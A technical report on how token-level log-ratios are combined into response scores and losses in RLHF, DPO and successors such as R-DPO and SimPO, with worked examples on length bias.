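# Token-Level and Sequence-Level Accounting in Preference and Regularization Objectives

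## How a response's score is built from its tokens

A large language model writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Much of the training that turns the model into a usable assistant starts from judgments of whole responses. A person compares two answers and picks one, or a program checks whether the result of a calculation is right. But training adjusts the probability of each next token. The designers of a training objective therefore have to decide how to combine hundreds or thousands of token-level numbers into one number for a response, and the numbers for many responses into one loss. They can add, average, divide by a constant, or keep some tokens and drop the rest. The choice is often a single line of code, but it changes how much long responses count relative to short ones, and early tokens relative to late ones.

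Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_{|y|})$ for the response, with $|y|$ its length in tokens. At step $t$ the model reads the prompt and the tokens so far, $y_{<t}$, and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it and runs the model again, until the draw is a special end-of-text token. This is autoregressive generation. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the response is a product over its tokens, and the logarithm of that probability is a sum:

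$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The product must include the end-of-text token to give the probability that a text is exactly $y$, rather than the probability that it begins with $y$. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) writes this token as a separate factor. In this report, it is the final token, $y_{|y|}$.

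Each token's conditional probability is at most 1, so adding a token either lowers the response's log-probability or leaves it unchanged. If each token has probability 0.5, a 100-token response has log-probability −69 and a 200-token response has −139, regardless of their quality.

Most of the objectives in this field compare two models: the policy $\pi_\theta$, which is the model in training, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that usually dates from just before this stage of training. The log-ratio of a token is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. Call it $d_t$. Because both log-probabilities are sums, the log-ratio of the whole response is a sum too:

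$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} d_t .$$

A positive total means that training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model.

### Training on preferences and on checkable answers

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, describe the standard pipeline of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on prompts with good responses. They then collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and fit a reward model $r(x, y)$ to them. In OpenAI's version, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, recount, labelers typically ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model learns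 from the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

The difference inside $\sigma$ is the margin. Under the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, $\sigma$ turns the margin into the probability that the annotator prefers $y_w$. The formula has no terms for individual tokens because the reward model gives each response a single number.

In the third stage the policy generates its own responses, the reward model scores them, and the policy's parameters move so as to increase

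$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is the expected log-ratio over responses that the policy generates, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalized. Ahmadian and colleagues note that the model's text loses coherence without the penalty. Policy-gradient methods carry out this optimization. They raise the log-probability of responses that score above some baseline, which are said to have a positive advantage, and lower that of the others. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the usual choice in early RLHF.

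Two later families of methods are equally important. Direct methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimization (DPO), train on the pairs without a separate reward model. They replace $r$ in the pairwise loss with $\beta$ times the policy's summed log-ratio. Methods in the second family, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), sample a group of responses to the same prompt and use the group's mean score as the baseline. Developers often use them for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

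### One action or many

Reinforcement learning describes a learner that takes an action in some state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Text generation can fit this scheme in two ways. In the token-action view, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token, which is appended to form the new state. In the one-action view, the prompt is the only state and the entire response is a single action with a single reward. This setting is called a contextual bandit. The one-action view extends to conversations and tool use. *SeeUPO* (2026) treats each turn as one action, and the environment's reply then causes a real change of state, unlike appending a token.

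Practice mixes the two. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, call it a contradiction that classical RLHF learns its reward for whole responses and then runs PPO token by token. PPO implementations bridge the gap by paying the reward model's score at the last token and charging the KL penalty at every token:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta d_t & t < |y| \\ r(x, y) - \beta d_t & t = |y| \end{cases}$$

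Over the response, these token rewards sum to $r(x,y) - \beta \sum_t d_t$, the same penalized reward as in the one-action view. The apparent contradiction is therefore only about how the algorithm assigns credit within the response.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue for dropping the token-action view. In their view, partial responses are not worth modeling because the reward arrives only at the end and appending a token involves no chance. They compared one-action and token-action versions of REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, on two base models of about 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 judge the outputs against existing responses. On summarization, the one-action version won 70.7% of its comparisons and the token-action version won 70.4%. On dialogue, the win rates were 37.9% and 36.4% with one base model, and 55.3% and 52.3% with the other. These gaps are small, and the two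 versions also used different baselines (a running average of rewards in one, a learned estimate for each prefix in the other). The result is therefore better evidence that ignoring partial responses does no harm than that the one-action version is superior. It is also weak evidence about reasoning traces of many thousands of tokens, because outputs averaged under 50 tokens for both methods in the dialogue runs where the paper reports lengths.

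There is a mathematical reason to expect near-equality. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so for a response with reward $R(y)$,

$$R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The left side is the update for one action, and the right side is the update for $|y|$ actions that all receive the same reward. The two updates are the same as long as the policy trains on its own fresh samples and later reward is not discounted. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains on similar grounds that virtually all RLHF code omits discounting because the reward applies to the response as a whole, and there is no principled reason to shrink the contribution of earlier tokens.

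KL behaves the same way. Start from the expected log-ratio of a response and replace it with the sum of the $d_t$. For each position, hold the prefix fixed and average over the next token, which gives the KL divergence between two next-token distributions. Then average over prefixes. The result, which Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, also derive, is

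$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The prefixes have to come from the policy. Responses can vary in length without causing a problem, because Amini and colleagues set up both models so that they can only repeat the end-of-text token once it appears, which makes every later term zero.

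Dividing by the length $|y|$ breaks both identities. The policy-gradient update becomes the gradient of expected reward per token, $\mathbb{E}[R(y)/|y|]$, rather than of expected reward, and the expected log-ratio is no longer a KL divergence. Suppose a policy gives probability 0.5 each to a 100-token response and a 10-token response, while the reference model gives them 0.068 and 0.824. Their summed log-ratios are about 2 and −0.5, and the KL divergence is 0.75. The per-token averages are 0.02 and −0.05, with an expectation of −0.015, which can't be a KL divergence because it is negative.

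Authors do not always say when they switch between summing and averaging over tokens. Wang and colleagues derive the REINFORCE gradient as a sum over tokens, then restate it for language models with $1/|y|$ in front, without comment. Elsewhere they treat an averaged and a summed log-likelihood as equal "up to a scaling constant", which is true only when all the texts have the same length.

### The rules for combining token terms

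Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the loss term of token $t$ in response $i$, in a batch of $B$ responses. An aggregation rule turns these terms into one loss. The plain sum adds the terms within each response and leaves length alone:

$$L_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \ell_{i,t}$$

Sequence averaging takes the mean within each response first, so that every response has equal weight:

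$$L_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \ell_{i,t}$$

Token averaging pools all the tokens of the batch, or of a group within it, and gives each token equal weight:

$$L_{\text{tok}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{B} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_{i=1}^{B} |y_i|}$$

A constant denominator divides each response's sum by a fixed number $C$, such as the maximum length the software allows:

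$$L_{\text{const}} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{1}{C} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \ell_{i,t}$$

Finally, a designer can attach a weight to each token:

$$L_{\text{weight}} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} w_{i,t}\, \ell_{i,t}$$

Sampling tokens is the special case in which the weights are 1 for the tokens drawn and 0 for the rest.

Lambert's *Lecture 4*, the slides that accompany the textbook, compares three of these rules on two responses of 5 and 10 tokens. The last token in each response has loss 10, and every other token has loss 1. The table adds the plain sum to the comparison, and the weights shown include division by 2, the number of responses in the batch.

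| Rule | Batch loss | Weight of a token in the short response | Weight of a token in the long response | Long response's share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Sequence averaging | 2.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Token averaging | 2.2 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 67% |
| Constant denominator, $C = 10$ | 1.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 67% |

The sum and the constant denominator differ only by the factor $C$, which a change in learning rate can offset. Token averaging gives the same proportions within this one batch, but it divides by the number of tokens in the batch, so each token in a given response counts for less when the other responses are long. The order of operations also matters. Much training code splits a batch into smaller pieces and adds up their gradients before taking a step, and Lambert warns that this can flip the balance between short and long responses.

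A basic policy-gradient loss is linear in its token terms, so the aggregation rule only sets their weights. A pairwise preference loss instead applies $\sigma$ to the margin between two response scores, so the aggregation rule affects the loss through a nonlinear function. Replacing a sum with an average can also reverse which response currently has the higher score.

### Two responses, two rankings

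For example, response A might have 100 tokens with a log-ratio of 0.05 each, and response B might have 300 tokens with a log-ratio of 0.02 each.

| Score | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-ratios | 5 | 6 | B |
| Average per token | 0.05 | 0.02 | A |
| Sum divided by a constant 300 | 0.017 | 0.02 | B |
| Sum over 100 tokens drawn at random | 5 | 2 | A |
| Sum with weight $0.99^{\,t-1}$ on token $t$ | 3.2 | 1.9 | A |

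The first two rankings are both correct, but they compare different quantities. The sum measures how far the policy has moved on the whole response: B is about 400 times as likely as under the reference model ($e^6$), and A about 150 times ($e^5$). The average measures the movement per token, roughly 5% for A and 2% for B. At these rates, B's sum exceeds A's once B is longer than 250 tokens, even if the quality of its content stays the same. The log-ratios of 100 tokens drawn from B always sum to 2 here, and would sum to 2 in expectation if they were uneven. Multiplying by 300/100 recovers the full sum of 6. Without that correction, sampling the same number of tokens from each response amounts to ranking by the average.

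Reversing the signs reverses both rankings. If A averages −0.05 per token and B averages −0.02, their summed log-ratios are −5 and −6, so A ranks first by the sum and B by the average. A summed log-ratio therefore tends to favor longer responses when the typical token's log-ratio is positive and shorter ones when it is negative.

Researchers in machine translation met a one-sided form of the problem years earlier. Their systems used beam search, which extends several partial translations in parallel and keeps those with the highest summed log-probability. Log-probabilities are never positive, so each additional word can only lower the sum. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) explains that this favors short translations and that a wider search is better at finding them. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that outputs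 under large beams shrank to a fraction of the correct length. Dividing the score by length recovered most of the lost quality, and so did adding a tuned bonus for every word.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) divides the sum of a translation's token log-probabilities by its length to the power $\alpha$, where 0 gives the sum and 1 the average. Values of 0.6 to 0.7 usually worked best. Together with a second correction, for source words left untranslated, this raised the English–French system's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 30.3 to 31.4. The corrections helped less after reinforcement learning had refined the model. Developers could change $\alpha$ quickly because translation systems applied the rule only when choosing among candidates from a trained model. In preference training, the rule shapes the model's parameters, so undoing its effect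 requires training again.

An aggregation rule can carry a hidden preference over token position as well as length. The last row of the table puts A first because a weight of $0.99^{\,t-1}$ gives token 300 about a twentieth of the influence of token 1, so most of B has little effect on its score. Any scheme that samples, truncates or discounts unevenly along the response has a similar effect, whether or not its designer intended to favor part of the response.

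The choice between token and sequence averaging can also change which responses dominate the update, even when every response has the right score. If A and B are in the same batch, B holds 300 of the 400 token weights under token averaging, but half the total weight under sequence averaging. If the long responses in a batch are mostly failed attempts at hard problems, token averaging gives those failures more weight in each step than sequence averaging would, even though the rewards are identical.

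## Summed log-ratios in DPO

DPO scores a response by $\beta$ times its summed log-ratio. The sum follows from the penalized reward objective in the previous section, which applies both the reward and the KL penalty to the whole response. Writers disagree about whether the sum favors long or short responses.

### From a penalized reward to a sum

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take any reward function $r$ and ask which policy maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Writing the divergence as an expected log-ratio and dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimization:

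$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now define a distribution that reweights the reference model's responses by their reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the quantity to minimize equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

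Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. DPO avoids that by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} d_t + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

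$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} d_{w,t} - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} d_{l,t}.$$

DPO sums the per-token log-ratios because, by the chain rule of probability, a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' conditional log-probabilities. If each response's reward were divided by its length, the $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms would no longer cancel, because $\beta \log Z(x)/|y_w|$ and $\beta \log Z(x)/|y_l|$ differ whenever the lengths do. A loss built on averages may still train a good model, but it needs a different justification.

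Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues also prove that this form can represent any preferences. As long as the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, any reward function equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of some policy, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. This includes rewards that increase with length, decrease with it or don't depend on it. Any length bias in DPO must therefore come from the labels or from how training arrives at a policy from limited data.

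### Token log-ratios as advantages

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derive the same loss in the token-action view. Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus the tokens before position $t$, and let $V(s_t)$ be the reward still to come from there under the optimal policy, minus the KL penalty still to pay. For the optimal policy,

$$\beta d_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is any reward paid at token $t$. The right side is the token's advantage: its immediate reward plus the change in prospects that it brings. In the sum over a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is the total reward minus $V(s_1)$, the value of the bare prompt, and this equals the $\beta \log Z(x)$ of the first derivation when the reward arrives at the end.

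Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a three-token response earns a reward of 2 at the end. The value is 1 at the prompt, 1.5 after the first token and 0.5 after the second. The log-ratios are 0.5, −1 and 1.5, which sum to 1, the reward minus the prompt's value. The first two sum to −0.5, which reflects only a change in predicted reward. At the optimum, a filler token that leaves the value unchanged has a log-ratio of zero, so it adds nothing to the score.

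A trained policy only approximates this, because the labels constrain the sums over whole responses, while the split among tokens depends on how the model generalizes. To see whether the split was sensible, Rafailov and colleagues trained the open model Pythia 2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts. They edited a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing a salary of 38 thousand to 250 thousand and an entry-level position to a management one. The trained model's token log-ratios changed at the edited words and stayed about the same elsewhere. This result is encouraging, but it is qualitative and comes from selected examples.

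Rafailov and colleagues also applied beam search to the trained model. With five beams, its win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries, as judged by GPT-4, was 10–15% higher than without search. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became far longer, whereas wide beams had shortened the output in machine translation. They interpret the increase in length as over-optimization of the implicit reward.

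### Where length enters the gradient

Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m) \left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right].$$

Training raises the log-probability of every token in the preferred response with the coefficient $\beta\sigma(-m)$, and lowers that of every token in the rejected response with the same coefficient. As Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, put it, DPO gives every token's term an equal weight of 1. The coefficient is near $\beta$ when the policy ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin and near zero when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. (The appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* prints the margin with its sign reversed; the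 version in the main text is correct.)

Length therefore affects both the number of terms in the brackets and the margin inside $\sigma$. The common claim that pairs with long preferred responses dominate training is based only on the number of terms. To test this claim, the table compares a pair with 100 tokens in total and a pair with 400, at $\beta = 0.1$. Every preferred token is assumed to have gained the log-ratio in the first column, and every rejected token to have lost as much. Total weight is the number of tokens times $\sigma(-m)$.

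| Log-ratio gained per token | Margin, 100 tokens | Margin, 400 tokens | Total weight, 100 tokens | Total weight, 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (wrong direction) | −0.5 | −2 | 62 | 352 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 45 | 124 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 | 38 | 48 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 4 | 27 | 7 |

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every margin is zero and the long pair has four times the weight of the short one. As the margins grow, the long pair's advantage shrinks and then reverses. For a given movement per token, total weight peaks at a margin of about 1.3, and beyond that point it falls as pairs get longer. The claim that long pairs dominate is therefore right about early training and about hard or mislabeled pairs, which the policy still ranks wrongly or with a margin near zero, but not about training as a whole.

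Total weight is also only a rough guide to the size of an update, because the gradients of different tokens can reinforce or cancel one another. Total weight depends on the combined length of the two responses, regardless of which is longer. At the start of training, a pair with a 300-token preferred response and a 100-token rejected one has the same total weight as a pair with those lengths reversed.

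This weight affects the length of the model's output to the extent that it changes the probability of the end-of-text token, which ends a response when the model samples it. Raising the probability of another token lowers the end-of-text token's score in proportion to that token's current probability of ending the text, which is close to zero in the middle of a sentence. Most tokens in a long preferred response therefore have little direct effect on whether the model stops. The effect is concentrated where stopping was plausible, such as at the end of a paragraph.

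### Whether the sum favors short or long responses

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, warns that summed DPO can favor short responses because each additional token lowers a response's log-probability. By contrast, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that the DPO gradient encourages verbosity if preferred responses are systematically longer, and *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, says it uses averages because the margin grows with the number of tokens.

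The argument that summing favors short responses applies to raw log-probabilities, but DPO compares log-ratios. It subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which falls with length in much the same way as the policy's. At the start of training, every response has a log-ratio of exactly zero, regardless of length. In Roitman's own worked example, the preferred answer has a log-probability of −15.3 under the policy and −16.1 under the reference model, while the rejected answer has −12.8 and −12.5. The rejected answer ranks first by raw log-probability, but the preferred answer ranks first by log-ratio, with 0.8 against −0.3.

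Once training has begun, the direction of length bias depends on the sign of the typical token's log-ratio, as in the earlier example of responses A and B. Log-ratios that scatter around zero favor neither long nor short responses, but they make the scores of long responses vary more. A larger absolute margin can therefore occur with length bias in either direction or with none.

Negative log-ratios are common in practice. Rafailov and colleagues show in *From r to Q* that the average implicit reward on text from the reference model equals

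$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big),$$

which is zero at the start and negative as soon as the policy has moved. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. Those responses then resemble its own output, and their implicit rewards should fall on average too. In the summarization runs the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses both fell while the margin between them grew. Without the earlier fine-tuning, the preferred responses stayed above zero. So the same loss can give longer training responses higher scores in one setup and lower scores in another.

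Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a theory of why DPO should lead to long outputs. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two response probabilities, $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, and find that the sizes of the derivatives have the ratio

$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}.$$

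A longer response usually has a lower probability and therefore a larger derivative. They argue that if the preferred response is longer, DPO mainly raises its probability. If the rejected response is longer, DPO mainly lowers its probability, which does little to promote the shorter preferred response. Together, these effects would make the model more verbose.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. Training changes parameters, and a parameter's effect on a response's probability is proportional to that probability: $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. This factor cancels the one that makes the derivative large for an improbable response, leaving the gradient above, with the same coefficient for both responses. For a 200-token preferred response and a 100-token rejected one, with every token at probability 0.5, the ratio of the derivatives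 with respect to the two probabilities would be about $10^{30}$. If this ratio governed training, the rejected response would have almost no influence. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also states that the derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities differ in size, but they are equal in size because the loss depends only on the difference between those log-probabilities.

Liu and colleagues support the theory with measurements on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs. The preferred response tended to have a lower log-probability than the rejected one when it was longer, and a higher log-probability when it was shorter. They take this difference in log-probability to reflect the implicit reward, but the difference leaves out the reference model, and raw log-probabilities would show the same pattern before training.

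Their measurements of output length do not depend on the theory. They trained six models with DPO, and all six models' answers to the prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, became longer, by 8% to 41%. On a second benchmark, MT-Bench, answers became longer for five of the six models but shrank from 359 tokens to 321 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Their remedy, LD-DPO, reduces the weight of tokens beyond the length of the shorter response, and it could work even if their explanation is wrong.

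### The experiments of Park and colleagues

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this growth under DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They used two datasets with human labels: Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and the Reddit summaries. Preferred responses were slightly longer in both, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries.

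They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on each task, trained it with DPO at $\beta$ values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled answers to 256 held-out prompts. The answers averaged about twice the length of those in the datasets, and many were far outside the datasets' range of lengths. Smaller values of $\beta$ produced longer answers. On dialogue, answer length almost doubled within the first tenth of an epoch. The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point, while the answers kept getting longer.

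To counter this, Park and colleagues subtract a penalty $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the original objective. The derivation runs as before, with $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r(x,y)$. The best policy is now proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}$, and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} d_t + \alpha|y| + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Annotators still choose according to $r$, so the penalized loss is

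$$L_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

The plus sign is correct for a length penalty. When the preferred response is longer, the length term already accounts for part of the label, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a 300-token preferred response and a 100-token rejected one, the term is 2, and the initial coefficient falls from $0.5\beta$ to $0.12\beta$. If the shorter response is preferred instead, the coefficient rises to $0.88\beta$. A minus sign would reverse both effects and reward length.

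The penalty brought output lengths close to those of the model before DPO. At equal $\beta$, it made no statistically significant difference to win rates. The gains that Park and colleagues emphasize, close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summarization, come from comparing penalized runs at a small $\beta$ with unpenalized runs at $\beta = 0.5$ that had the same average length. A developer who wants short answers therefore does better with a length penalty than with a larger $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to the reference model.

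To find the cause of the growth, Park and colleagues plotted implicit reward against length. They found little or no correlation on the datasets' responses, but on the trained policy's responses, length explained 30–46% of the variance in implicit reward. They conclude that the implicit reward acquires a length bias outside its training distribution, and that the policy exploits this bias, much as a policy in classical RLHF exploits flaws in a separate reward model.

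The second correlation may have a simpler source. On text that the policy generates, each position's expected log-ratio is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so adding positions tends to raise the sum. Almost any policy that has moved away from the reference model throughout its responses would show such a correlation on its own samples, even if it was trained on labels that ignored length. On text from the reference model, the expected log-ratio is zero or negative, so the correlation would disappear or reverse. A better test of whether the implicit reward favors longer responses would be to score a third model's responses, holding quality fixed and varying length.

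### Length bias in the labels and in the loss

Annotators may prefer longer responses, either for their length or because longer responses tend to be more detailed. A policy that learns this preference is fitting its data. The loss itself has a length bias only if it pushes the policy toward longer or shorter outputs even when the labels contain no length preference.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, summed DPO has no bias of the second kind. Suppose a coin flip decides each label. Every pair is then equally likely to appear in either order, the gradients cancel on average at the start, and the expected loss is lowest when every margin is zero, so the policy stays at the reference model. Suppose instead that the labels follow a reward $r$. The optimal policy's probability of producing a response of length $n$ is

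$$P^*(n) \propto P_{\text{ref}}(n)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big|\, |y| = n\big].$$

If rewards have the same distribution at every length, the expectation is a constant and the distribution of lengths does not change.

The formula also shows how a slight preference in the labels can produce much longer outputs. If the reward rises by 0.001 per token, annotators choose a response that is 100 tokens longer 52.5% of the time, other things being equal. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the longer response's probability relative to the shorter one's by $e$, or about 2.7. The factor is 1.2 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 7.4 at $\beta = 0.05$. Park and colleagues observed the same order, with the longest answers at the smallest $\beta$. So a 5% gap in the data and a doubling of output length are not by themselves evidence of a fault in the loss.

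Real training sets are finite, and most pairs have a single label. The policy can therefore keep lowering the loss by widening every margin, and the data no longer determine the final policy. The uneven weights in the table above could matter in this setting, because they affect which pairs shape the policy first. Any bias in the loss would have to arise under these conditions, and the size of the length gap in the data does not reliably predict whether it does. Huang and colleagues found that UltraFeedback's preferred responses average 269 tokens and its rejected ones 235, a larger relative gap than in either of the datasets with human labels. Yet when Park and colleagues trained the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 on UltraFeedback at $\beta = 0.1$, its average answer grew only from 252 tokens to 276. The model and the test prompts also differed from those in the main experiments, so the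 comparison does not isolate the cause.

Experiments that vary the labels and the loss separately would be more informative. Shuffling the labels removes every preference, so any consistent change in length must come from the loss and the optimizer. A second experiment would compare pairs whose preferred responses are longer, equal in length and shorter, with similar differences in quality. If outputs grow in the first case and shrink in the last, the labels determine the direction of the change; if they grow in all three, there is another cause. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), which introduced SamPO, a DPO variant that samples tokens, includes an experiment on pairs split by length. Huang and colleagues describe another suitable dataset, in which a reward model ranked Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses. The preferred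 responses average 357 tokens and the rejected ones 366, so if plain DPO on these pairs produced longer outputs, the increase would be hard to attribute to a simple preference for length in the labels.

A third experiment keeps the pairs fixed and replaces the sum with an average, as SimPO and other length-normalized methods do. This tests the aggregation rule directly only if $\beta$ is retuned for each version. Dividing by a few hundred tokens shrinks the margin by the same factor, so with $\beta$ unchanged, the two runs would also differ in how soon the coefficient $\sigma(-m)$ begins to fall.

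## Averaging over tokens in preference objectives

Several successors of DPO divide each response's score by its length before they compute the margin. In the best known of them, SimPO, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model. They score a response by its average log-probability and require the preferred response to win by a target margin $\gamma$:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

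Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model and averages the log-ratios:

$$L_{\text{LN}} = -\log \sigma(\bar m), \qquad \bar m = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} d_{w,t} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} d_{l,t}.$$

Meng and colleagues argue that training should use the quantity that guides generation, which they take to be approximately the average log-probability. DPO does not do this. In about half of the training pairs that their DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward, the preferred response had the lower average log-probability. The argument is strongest for beam search, which ranks whole candidates by such a score, and weaker for their own evaluations, which sampled or picked one token at a time and never compared complete responses. A more practical advantage is that training without a reference model took about 20% less time and 10% less memory than a standard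 DPO implementation.

The two losses are closely related. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, point out that length-normalized DPO amounts to SimPO with a different target margin for each pair. That margin is $\beta$ times the gap between the reference model's average log-probabilities for the two responses. (Their formula omits the factor $\beta$.)

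The reference model can still change the ranking. In the running example, response A has 100 tokens with a log-ratio of 0.05 each, and response B has 300 tokens with a log-ratio of 0.02 each. Suppose the reference model's average log-probability is −0.80 on A and −0.60 on B. The policy's averages are then −0.75 and −0.58. Length-normalized DPO ranks A first, but SimPO ranks B first because B was already more predictable under the reference model.

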